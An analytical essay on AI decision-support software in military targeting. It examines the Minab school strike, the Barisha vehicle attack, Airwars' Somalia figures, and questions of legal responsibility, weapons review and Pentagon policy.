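Investigators should also ask whether the strike would have happened without the software. If staff had already chosen the target, an error by the program made no difference. The program can also lead to a strike on civilians without making an error, by drawing attention to something people would have overlooked.

### The school in Minab

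On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article on Crust News, a site hostile to the Trump administration. Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, gives at least 165 dead, and Bloomberg counted at least 123 children.

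The Pentagon has published none of its findings. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, the furthest an official has gone on the record is to testify that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. That official was Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command. Public information about the causes comes from officials and others who spoke to reporters. A few newsrooms did most of the original reporting, chiefly the New York Times in March, CNN in July and Bloomberg in September. Many other articles repeat their reports, so ten articles with the same detail may rest on one source. Officials who took part in an inquiry may also care which office gets the blame.

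### From the old listing to the launch

The school building had once been part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to a New York Times report excerpted by FlowingData, a statistics blog, officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Crust News reports that the agency's database still listed the school as part of the base, although a wall had separated the two for a decade.

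That is a fault in the data, but records about buildings always go out of date, and the organization decides how long staff may use one before rechecking it. Central Command could have blocked every target whose record nobody had verified within the past year. A program can enforce such a limit without AI by comparing two dates.

On September 19, Bloomberg reported that commercial satellite images had long shown the site's new use. Images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field, according to a summary by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026). None of these accounts describes an image-recognition program mistaking the school for a military building.

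In 2019, a US intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. The organization was at fault, because one of its own analysts had the correct information and its systems didn't pass it on. Investigators could compare that tool with the target database and count how many other targets have conflicting entries. Minab is unlikely to be the only one. The law professor Adil Haque, quoted by Common Dreams, noted that the intelligence on many of the targets was more than ten years old.

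Senior officers may also have known about the general problem. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before the war, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is right, it is a more serious failure than the lost note, because the people in charge could have ordered a new check of the whole list without knowing about this school. To confirm it, the inquiry would have to establish who received the warnings, when, and what they did about them.

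Bloomberg also named staffing cuts among the causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the administration, describes a "gutted civilian-protection office" and a targeting system doing work that used to take analysts hours. This makes it plausible that fewer people were available to look at each site, but it doesn't establish that any of the people who left would have looked at this one. The number of targets per analyst a year before the war and just before it began would be better evidence.

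The most direct link to AI is that, according to CCTV's summary, some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

Both statements can be true. If Maven had no such function in February, the software did not malfunction, and staff relied on a check that didn't exist. If it had the function and missed the school, the model was also at fault. Investigators could find out which by loading a known outdated record into the version of Maven in service on February 27 and checking what a user sees. Anyone approving a system can prevent the same confusion by requiring a written list of all checks, showing which ones the software performs and naming the person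 who performs each of the others.

The final step is approval. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes the base as a "deliberate target", meaning one that staff select in advance. It was probably on a list that Central Command has compiled over decades and that military lawyers examine. People would also have reviewed the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Semafor's sources were former military leaders describing the normal process, so their account is weak evidence of what anyone did with this target.

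If reviewers did look, the inquiry needs to establish which evidence they opened. A reviewer who only compared the coordinates with the database would have found that they matched. Ten people working around the clock for 48 hours would have had about 29 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, enough time to open a recent satellite image.

### Whether AI was at fault

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common kind of human mistake. Semafor's reporting supports their account, since the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets and this one was a fixed site on an old list. But six months later, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found an overreliance on AI.

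The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. People apparently chose the site without AI, and they may then have skipped a check because they thought software was doing it. That would be an error of omission caused by automation bias. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison with semi-autonomous warfare is loose, because officers had set the coordinates themselves before the launch.

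Less is known about what language models did. The Times reported that Anthropic's model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest and doesn't directly create targets. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account connects Claude to the record on the school. The logs should show whether any model summarized that record or moved the site up the list.

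Software could also have contributed by enabling such a large campaign. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to Hudson's essay *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). A force that can strike only 100 sites on the first day will probably choose the ones it knows best, while a force that can strike 1,000 will go further down its list, perhaps to targets whose records nobody has opened for years. This is only a hypothesis, but Central Command could test it by comparing the age of the records for the first day's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked targets.

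Haste during the fighting is a weaker explanation. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of targets struck at 13,000 by the one-month mark. That is about 400 a day after the first day, or about 324 if it took the 38 days that the Pentagon's AI chief counted. Staff had to find and check some of those targets during the war, but they could have reviewed the sites on the first day's list before it began. Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House that US forces had mostly exhausted the target list by July, according to O'Connor, who cites Axios.

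Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks AI that copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. An assumption about a building in Minab had gone unchallenged for years before Maven was involved. Lewis thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results of strikes.

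### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more open-source information about civilian activity, and Central Command has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

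The response to overreliance on AI therefore includes using more AI, this time to check target records. That is reasonable if the new checks work, since a program can compare thousands of records with recent images far faster than analysts can. But the effect of the checks depends on what the analysts do next. Suppose 200 planned targets have outdated records, and analysts checking by hand would find 140 of them.

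| | Outdated records missed |
|---|---|
| Analysts check every target by hand | 60 |
| Software finds 80%, analysts check only what it flags | 40 |
| Software finds 60%, analysts check only what it flags | 80 |
| Software finds 80%, analysts still check every target | 12 |

The table assumes that analysts confirm every correct flag and that, in the last row, their mistakes are unrelated to the software's. In the third row, adding the software makes things worse, because staff stop looking at sites it hasn't flagged. Central Command should therefore measure how many known outdated records the new function finds. Minab can't be a test case, because the developers made their changes with it in mind.

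Pentagon officials told reporters that Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases itself. That limit is sensible because a program that could rewrite records might also relabel a school as a base. But if nobody corrects a flagged record, the flag helps with only one strike. An overseer could ask how many flags led to a correction and how long each correction took.

### The unreleased findings

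The military began an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the investigation's findings reached Central Command in April. The official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

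In May, Cooper called the investigation complex and promised to publish its findings when it was done. Lawmakers demanded those findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). Accounts of a July CNN report differ on what happened to the standard intelligence review that should follow such a strike. The Jerusalem Post wrote that the Pentagon had delayed the review, while Crust News wrote that nobody had ever ordered it.

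In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, and that it had been almost finished for months. On November 26, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon still had not released it. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran had concluded in September that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it didn't consider the mission's report credible.

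Searching a decade of records takes time, and some details of how the United States finds targets will stay secret, but the Pentagon could publish when someone last verified the record, how many people opened it before the strike, and whether Maven displayed any warning. These facts would settle most of the argument about AI without helping an enemy much.

### The vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published with The Intercept by Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, describes an attack about 300 meters away. A farm worker named Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day at an olive press. US surveillance was concentrated on the compound, and nobody had noticed their vehicle until Maven's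 software detected it. The ground commander then called in an attack, and helicopters killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim. After an investigation by the radio network NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

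If Barakat's account is right, the program correctly detected a vehicle, and the strike was wrong because somebody then misjudged the people in it to be a threat. A test that counts correct detections would record this one as a success, and a particularly good one, because the people watching had missed the vehicle.

AI probably made more difference here than in Minab. The site in Minab was already on a list, but the commander here might never have known about the three men without the detection. Still, a person might have seen the vehicle a minute later, or the vehicle might have done something that looked threatening. To judge the decision, an investigator would need the video, the exact wording of the alert and the time between the alert and the order to attack.

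According to Manson's book, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the first generation of Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times with less than 10 percent. These figures are not specific to Barisha, but they suggest that commanders at the time had good reason to have a person confirm what a detection meant before acting on it.

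### Airwars' figures for Somalia

A single strike can't show whether AI changes how much civilian harm occurs, so Shabibi looked at Somalia, where US forces had been fighting the armed group al-Shabaab with raids and drone strikes for more than a decade. Maven arrived at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017, according to Manson. Its developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Airwars had been recording alleged US strikes there since 2007, which makes it possible to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after.

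| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The higher rate accounts for the remaining 19.

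The evidence that each strike became more dangerous is weaker than it looks. The fractions in the table are consistent with 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones harming civilians, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The average number of deaths per strike is even less stable, because a few very deadly strikes can change it a lot.

The rise in the number of strikes is too large to be due to chance, but AI is only one possible cause. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Shabibi's investigation, the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private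 contractors took on a larger role.

Strikes had already become more frequent before Maven was available. Amnesty International counted at least 35 strikes in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, and Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, described the sudden increase as a direct response to Trump's directive.

The change in the rules probably doesn't explain the whole increase either, at least if its effect was immediate. The 153 strikes in the two years after Maven arrived average about 6.4 a month. If US forces had kept up that pace from March 2017 on, they would have carried out about 57 strikes in the nine months before Maven, leaving only 7 of the 64 earlier strikes for the preceding 15 months. Amnesty's lower count for 2017 also makes 57 look too high, although the two groups count differently. So the pace probably kept rising after Maven arrived. Maven may have contributed, since its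 purpose was to find more targets faster, but commanders may also have needed time to make full use of the looser rules.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases.

### A comparison that could answer the question

Airwars' existing records could support a better comparison if the "before" period started in late March 2017 instead of December 2015, because both periods would then fall under the looser rules. The result would be imprecise, since a nine-month "before" period contains few strikes, but it would no longer mix the effect of Maven with that of the directive.

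The best study would compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. If 20 percent of strikes without AI harm civilians and AI halves that share, the study would need about 200 strikes of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In Somalia, there were only 153 strikes in the two years after Maven arrived. The Iran campaign had thousands, but Maven supported almost all of them, which leaves hardly any strikes without it for comparison.

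A force introducing a new tool can avoid this problem by first giving it to a randomly chosen half of its targeting teams. Tests before use that compare the old and new procedures on recorded cases can't show whether commanders would order more strikes with the tool.

Such a comparison must also use the same source for civilian harm in both periods. In 2019, US Africa Command maintained that hundreds of airstrikes and raids in Somalia over ten years had killed or injured only two civilians (The Intercept, 2019). If the earlier figure came from Airwars and the later one from the command, harm would appear to have almost disappeared. Official counts can also change when targeting standards change. Experts told The Intercept in 2020 that relaxed standards may lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants.

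Africa Command has announced at least 104 airstrikes in Somalia in 2026, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

The Pentagon can produce figures on civilian deaths when Congress requires them. In a mandated report, it accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). If future reports also recorded whether AI had detected, nominated or ranked each strike's target, outsiders could begin to separate the effect of AI from that of the rules.

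Harm per strike can fall while total harm rises, so a study should report both. With 153 strikes instead of 64, deaths per strike in Somalia would have had to fall from 0.39 to 0.16 to keep the total at 25. A tool that made each strike somewhat safer could still have led to more civilian deaths. More strikes could also shorten a war or replace ground fighting that would have killed more people, as supporters might argue, but that would need separate evidence. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory in Iran.

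### Evidence that AI reduced harm

A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Bot Mutiny's account of the statement includes no figures. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, The Intercept's version of Shabibi's investigation, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somalia figures don't establish that Maven increased harm either. Israel's claim that its tools reduced collateral damage in Gaza also lacks published error rates.

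AI could plausibly help, because software might catch mistakes that people make. In 2018, a US task force in Somalia spent months developing a target, then killed a woman and a child whom it had mistaken for one adult man. According to The Intercept (2023), which published the Pentagon's investigation, the task force never learned how many people it had killed. A program that counted the people entering and leaving their vehicle might have prevented the strike.

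The same investigation found that the task force had followed standard procedures in the strike, which killed a woman and a child. The procedures themselves therefore need examining, and an AI system that speeds them up without changing them would repeat the error.

The lack of measured benefits may also reflect what armed forces have bought. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". A fair test of whether AI can protect civilians would need a tool designed to do so, such as one that alerts the crew when someone walks into the blast area after the commander has approved the strike.

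## Who is responsible under law and policy

An investigation can establish which check failed before a wrong strike without settling who is responsible. A criminal court can convict a person, but usually only if prosecutors prove intent or knowledge. An armed force can discipline somebody for carelessness. A state can owe compensation even if no individual committed a crime. Software can't be held responsible in any of these ways, and Blanchard and Bruun point out that states agree people can't transfer their responsibility to a machine.

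Suppose a program labels a truck at the edge of a village as a rocket carrier. An analyst passes the label on, a commander approves a strike, and the strike kills a farmer who was moving hay.

### The operator

The operator is whoever reviews the program's output or fires the weapon. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. An analyst who honestly believed the truck carried rockets lacked that intent, even if the belief was careless. Following an order is no defense if the operator knew the order was unlawful or if the order was manifestly unlawful.

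An AI recommendation can help the defense or the prosecution in such a case. The analyst can cite the label and score on the screen as evidence of an honest belief. But the log may show that the analyst had a clear picture of hay bales open for 40 seconds before approving. Without the log, a prosecutor would have to prove this through witnesses.

Carelessness is easier to punish under military law. Under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, a court-martial can convict service members of dereliction if they neglect a duty they knew about or reasonably should have known about. If no rule required the analyst to open the video, a prosecutor would struggle to name the neglected duty. Whoever writes the review procedure therefore affects what the reviewer can be liable for.

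A breach of the law of war is not always a crime. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew believed it was firing at a different building, which the Taliban held. The US military investigated and found that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict, but it did not consider the attack a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties, and none faced criminal charges. AI was not the issue in that case, and the distinction between a breach and a crime predates its use in targeting.

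### The commander who approves

A commander who orders an attack is liable for that decision on the same basis as the operator. The Rome Statute also makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage.

Courts have disagreed about whether recklessness, meaning consciously taking an unjustified risk, is enough for criminal liability. Additional Protocol I treats certain attacks on civilians as grave breaches if the attacker acts "wilfully". In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read "wilfully" to include recklessness. Judges at the International Criminal Court held in 2009 that the Rome Statute's general standard of intent and knowledge does not include it. Recklessly approving an AI-recommended strike could therefore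 be criminal before one court and not before another.

In the strict legal sense, command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes by subordinates if the superiors knew of the crimes, or had enough information that they should have known, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A program is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime, so a wrong recommendation alone does not trigger this rule. The rule would apply if a commander did nothing after learning that analysts were knowingly passing civilians on as targets. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) uses the term more broadly when it says that command responsibility persists regardless of the technology, meaning that the commander still has to verify the target and weigh the expected harm.

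The duty to take precautions covers whatever is practicable in the circumstances at the time. Proving a breach requires evidence that a check was available, that there was time to make it and that nobody did, but not that anyone wanted to harm civilians. The state is responsible for a failure to take a precaution, although the failure is not a separate crime under the Rome Statute.

### A good-faith mistake

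Lawyers judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded at the time. In the Galić judgment, the tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The tribunal was discussing proportionality, but lawyers judge mistakes about a target's identity in much the same way, requiring the mistaken belief to be both honest and reasonable.

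Commanders are legally judged on what they reasonably believed when they acted, even if it turns out to be wrong. In 1948, a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully laying waste to northern Norway because he had reasonably feared a Soviet pursuit, which never came.

An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, applies the standard to an invented case. A commander receives a recommendation from an ally's model with a confidence score of 0.94 and has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 seconds for the legal officer to give advice. Neither built the model or can fully audit it. The article concludes that the reasonable-commander test still applies, but that Australia's published doctrine doesn't explain how a commander can meet it when given such a recommendation.

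In the case of the hay truck, the probable answer depends on what the commander knew and did:

| The commander's conduct | Reasonable? | Probable legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Checked current video and a second source, but both were misleading | Yes | No crime, and probably no breach |
| Had time to open video that showed the hay, but didn't | No | Breach of the duty to take precautions; possible discipline |
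| Knew that a recent check had found a third of such labels wrong, and approved without looking further | No | The same breach; possibly a crime where recklessness is enough |
| Recognized the farmer and approved anyway | No | War crime |

In the first three rows, the commander honestly relied on the program, but this fully excuses the commander only in the first. To rely on a program reasonably, a commander needs some idea of how often it is wrong, where testers tried it and how old its data are. If the force never established these facts, the commander may still have acted reasonably, and the failure lies with whoever put the program into service.

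Human Rights Watch argues that a force that shortens the time for checks by choosing an AI-enabled method of attack can't use that time pressure to excuse missing precautions. This is persuasive if the deadline comes from a plan to strike 1,000 targets in a day and the truck would still be there tomorrow, but less so if the truck is about to fire. A commander could also argue that hitting many launchers at once was necessary to prevent retaliation, and the definition of feasible precautions allows for military considerations. The plan should therefore record why the attack had to be so fast that only 90 seconds were left for checks.

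If scores of 0.94 are accurate, about 6 of every 100 targets with that score are wrong. A commander who approves one such target can honestly believe it is lawful, but if the errors are independent, a commander who approves 100 can be 99.8 percent sure that at least one is wrong. The law requires people to presume that somebody is a civilian when in doubt, but no treaty defines "doubt" as a percentage.

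Whoever sets the threshold for the whole list may therefore know more about the coming errors than anyone who approves a single strike. A prosecutor could argue that this person knew civilians would come under attack "in the ordinary course of events", the Rome Statute's phrase for knowledge of a consequence. The defense would reply that every strike was aimed at a fighter and that all methods of choosing targets produce some errors. No court appears to have considered the prosecutor's argument in a case involving an AI system. It would be stronger against someone who lowered the threshold because the list had run short than against someone who raised it after seeing the error rate.

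### The state

Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do in an armed conflict and must pay compensation for breaches if the case demands it. The state is therefore the easiest party to connect to a strike, because the analyst, the commander and the person who wrote the procedure all act for it, whichever of them made the decisive mistake.

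The claimant still has to prove a breach. Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake about a target counts as a breach, so the state might owe nothing in the first row of the table. In the second row, the unopened video would be strong evidence against the state. An AI recommendation doesn't weaken the connection to the state, but it can obscure the evidence. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the reasons for an output may be hard to reconstruct, especially if staff used the software early in the targeting cycle and later documents give only the result.

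Finding a court that can hear the case is often the larger obstacle. The ICC, which tries individuals, could take up the Minab strike only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court. States are also generally immune in each other's courts. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

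### Developers and suppliers

Developers could be criminally liable for helping someone commit a war crime, but prosecutors would have to prove at least that they knew about the crime. The Rome Statute is stricter and generally requires that they acted for the purpose of assisting the crime. Selling a program that sometimes mislabels trucks would not meet either standard.

Civil claims face different barriers. Families of Flight 655's passengers sued the US government and the makers of the Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992, largely because US law bars suits over the military's combat activities. A 1988 Supreme Court case, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, also protects suppliers of military equipment from claims about a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government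 of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government didn't.

The last condition gives suppliers a reason to report known flaws in writing. The first is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can specify its answers precisely in advance. The European Union's AI Act doesn't resolve this, since it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Human Rights Watch points to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which call for companies to make more thorough checks when they work in conflict areas but are not legally binding.

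After Minab, Palantir disclaimed responsibility for the underlying data and for finding flaws in the intelligence. That is reasonable for the data, because a US intelligence agency kept the outdated record. It is less convincing for how the software presents such a record, because a developer can decide whether users see how old the record is. Maven now also flags anomalies, so the contract should state who is responsible for those it misses.

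Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's report "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...". He also said he didn't know what part, if any, the model had played in the Minab strike. A supplier that knows so little about how its customer uses a model can't confirm that the human decision involves a real check.

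### The January 2026 strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, set a 30-day target for deploying new models and ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The strategy also set up seven priority projects, each with a single accountable leader. One project, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. Its leader is accountable for delivering the project, which is separate from being responsible for a strike.

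*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) contrasts the strategy's slogan "speed wins" with the annual defense act for 2026, which requires the Pentagon to weigh slower AI development against reduced security risks when it sets security requirements for contractors.

Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon rejected these limits on February 27, which made it unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The Pentagon then blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, but an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic an emergency stay on April 8, according to The Cove.

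Neither of Anthropic's limits covered decision support, and Claude was already in use within Maven. Winning the dispute would therefore not have made the company responsible for a recommendation that a person approved. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the military, not the supplier, judges whether a particular use is lawful.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 5, 2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a supplier could not withdraw a deployed model even if it had safety concerns about its use.

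That rule is reasonable because a model that suddenly stopped working could endanger troops, but it also limits what a supplier can do after discovering a serious fault. The supplier could still propose a repair, so contracts could require it to report such faults within a set time and require a named official to accept or reject the repair in writing. If the official left a known fault in place, responsibility for later errors would be much easier to assign.

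The memorandum also says that commanders remain "responsible and accountable", but that sentence refers to obligations about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, so it only weakly supports the claim that someone will be held accountable for a wrong strike abroad. Elsewhere, the memorandum does require AI systems to comply with applicable law.

### The responsibility-gap argument

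The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. For decision support, the argument runs as follows:

1. If an attack wrongly kills civilians, somebody should be answerable.
2. People are answerable only for what they could have foreseen and prevented.
3. The commander couldn't have detected the flaw in the recommendation.
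4. The people who built the program, supplied its data and put it into service each made a small contribution, and none could have foreseen this strike.
5. The program itself can't be answerable.

It follows that nobody is answerable for some wrongful deaths.

The first premise goes further than existing law. An honest human analyst can also mislead a commander, and the law already accepts that no one is criminally responsible for some deaths in war. Critics who argue that AI creates a new problem need to show that it makes such cases more common or harder to investigate. Speed and opaque models make both plausible, but no published count compares cases with and without AI.

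The second premise is reasonable for blame and punishment but not for compensation. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would pay for some kinds of harm to civilians in war even if nobody had broken the law. That would close the compensation gap for the farmer's family, although it would punish no one.

Defenders of the software usually dispute the third premise, arguing that a named human always decides and can always refuse. Rosen and Anderson-Samways answer that the system has structured the decision before that person gets involved. Dorsey and Bo (2025) similarly argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that these systems can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that matter legally. A commander can reject the truck as a target, but can't consider a family that the program left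 out of the harm estimate unless another source reveals that the family is there.

The reply works for a commander who had independent video and time to watch it, but not for one who saw a label and a score for 20 seconds. A commander's signature on a strike approval doesn't show what the commander could have known.

However, even if the system shaped the choice, somebody chose its threshold, decided how many minutes each reviewer would get, or accepted ten-year-old records. The fourth premise is therefore the weakest. Responsibility can be hard to divide when many people contribute, which Blanchard and Bruun call the "many hands" problem, but some of those people can foresee a pattern of errors even if they can't foresee a particular strike. CNN's sources said officials ignored warnings about old intelligence before Minab. If they did, those officials could have foreseen such a pattern.

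The argument is therefore partly right. After some wrong strikes, there will be no individual a court could convict, and decision support may increase the number of such cases. But the state is still answerable, and so are people who neglected their duties earlier in the process.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose designating one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force. This would prevent everyone from blaming someone else. It could also create what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The designated person would need the power to stop the attack, and the force should also name whoever approved the program, its threshold and the review times.

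### Whether the software needs a weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. An autonomous weapon clearly needs this review, but lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises does too.

According to Blanchard and Bruun, the International Committee of the Red Cross regards decision support built into a weapon platform as a means of warfare, and decision support that influences how forces use weapons as a method of warfare. Both would need review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the whole AI-enabled chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system.

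The case against requiring a legal review is that advice injures nobody until a person acts on it. Maps and intelligence reports also influence attacks, and reviewing every such tool would overwhelm the lawyers. The protocol does not define "means" or "method" precisely enough to settle the question. The United States isn't a party to it and reviews weapons under its own policy, though Assaad and Dorsey argue that the duty to review binds every state as customary law.

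A workable rule would require a review of any program whose errors could change who or what comes under attack. This would cover a program that nominates people as targets or estimates civilian harm, but not one that schedules truck repairs. A shared map would be a borderline case, because a misplaced symbol can lead to a strike on friendly troops.

Even a mandatory review might miss the main danger. Assaad and Dorsey write that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle have met the formal criteria, because the problem lay more in how the military used them. If reviewers had assumed that analysts would check recommendations carefully, their findings would have had little relevance to 20-second checks. To be useful, a review would have to limit approval to a stated purpose and set a minimum time for checking each recommendation, a maximum error rate and the permitted sources of data.

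Assaad and Dorsey also describe how an approval can become outdated. Project Maven began as a tool for analyzing video, and its users later used it for targeting. Models may also change after deployment. The Cove proposes that Australia require another review whenever somebody updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model. With a new model every month or two, full reviews could take up most of a legal staff's time. Lawyers could instead agree in advance which changes require only rerunning tests and which, such as a new purpose, require a full review.

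### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. These systems must be designed to let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Top officials must review some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

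A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may identify possible targets and point them out to the operator, so the directive can cover a targeting aid built into a weapon, but it does not cover the same aid on a screen at headquarters. The directive would require senior review of a drone that chose even one tank by itself, but not of a program that nominated 1,000 buildings for people to approve.

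"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 US statement that the appropriate level of judgment depends on the situation. The article also describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a particular tank formation that scatters before they arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks and their attacks violate the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

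NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update the directive. No revised version had appeared publicly by early December. The Pentagon could have issued an unpublished revision, but Basumallik and colleagues explain that a 2023 law requires it to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change.

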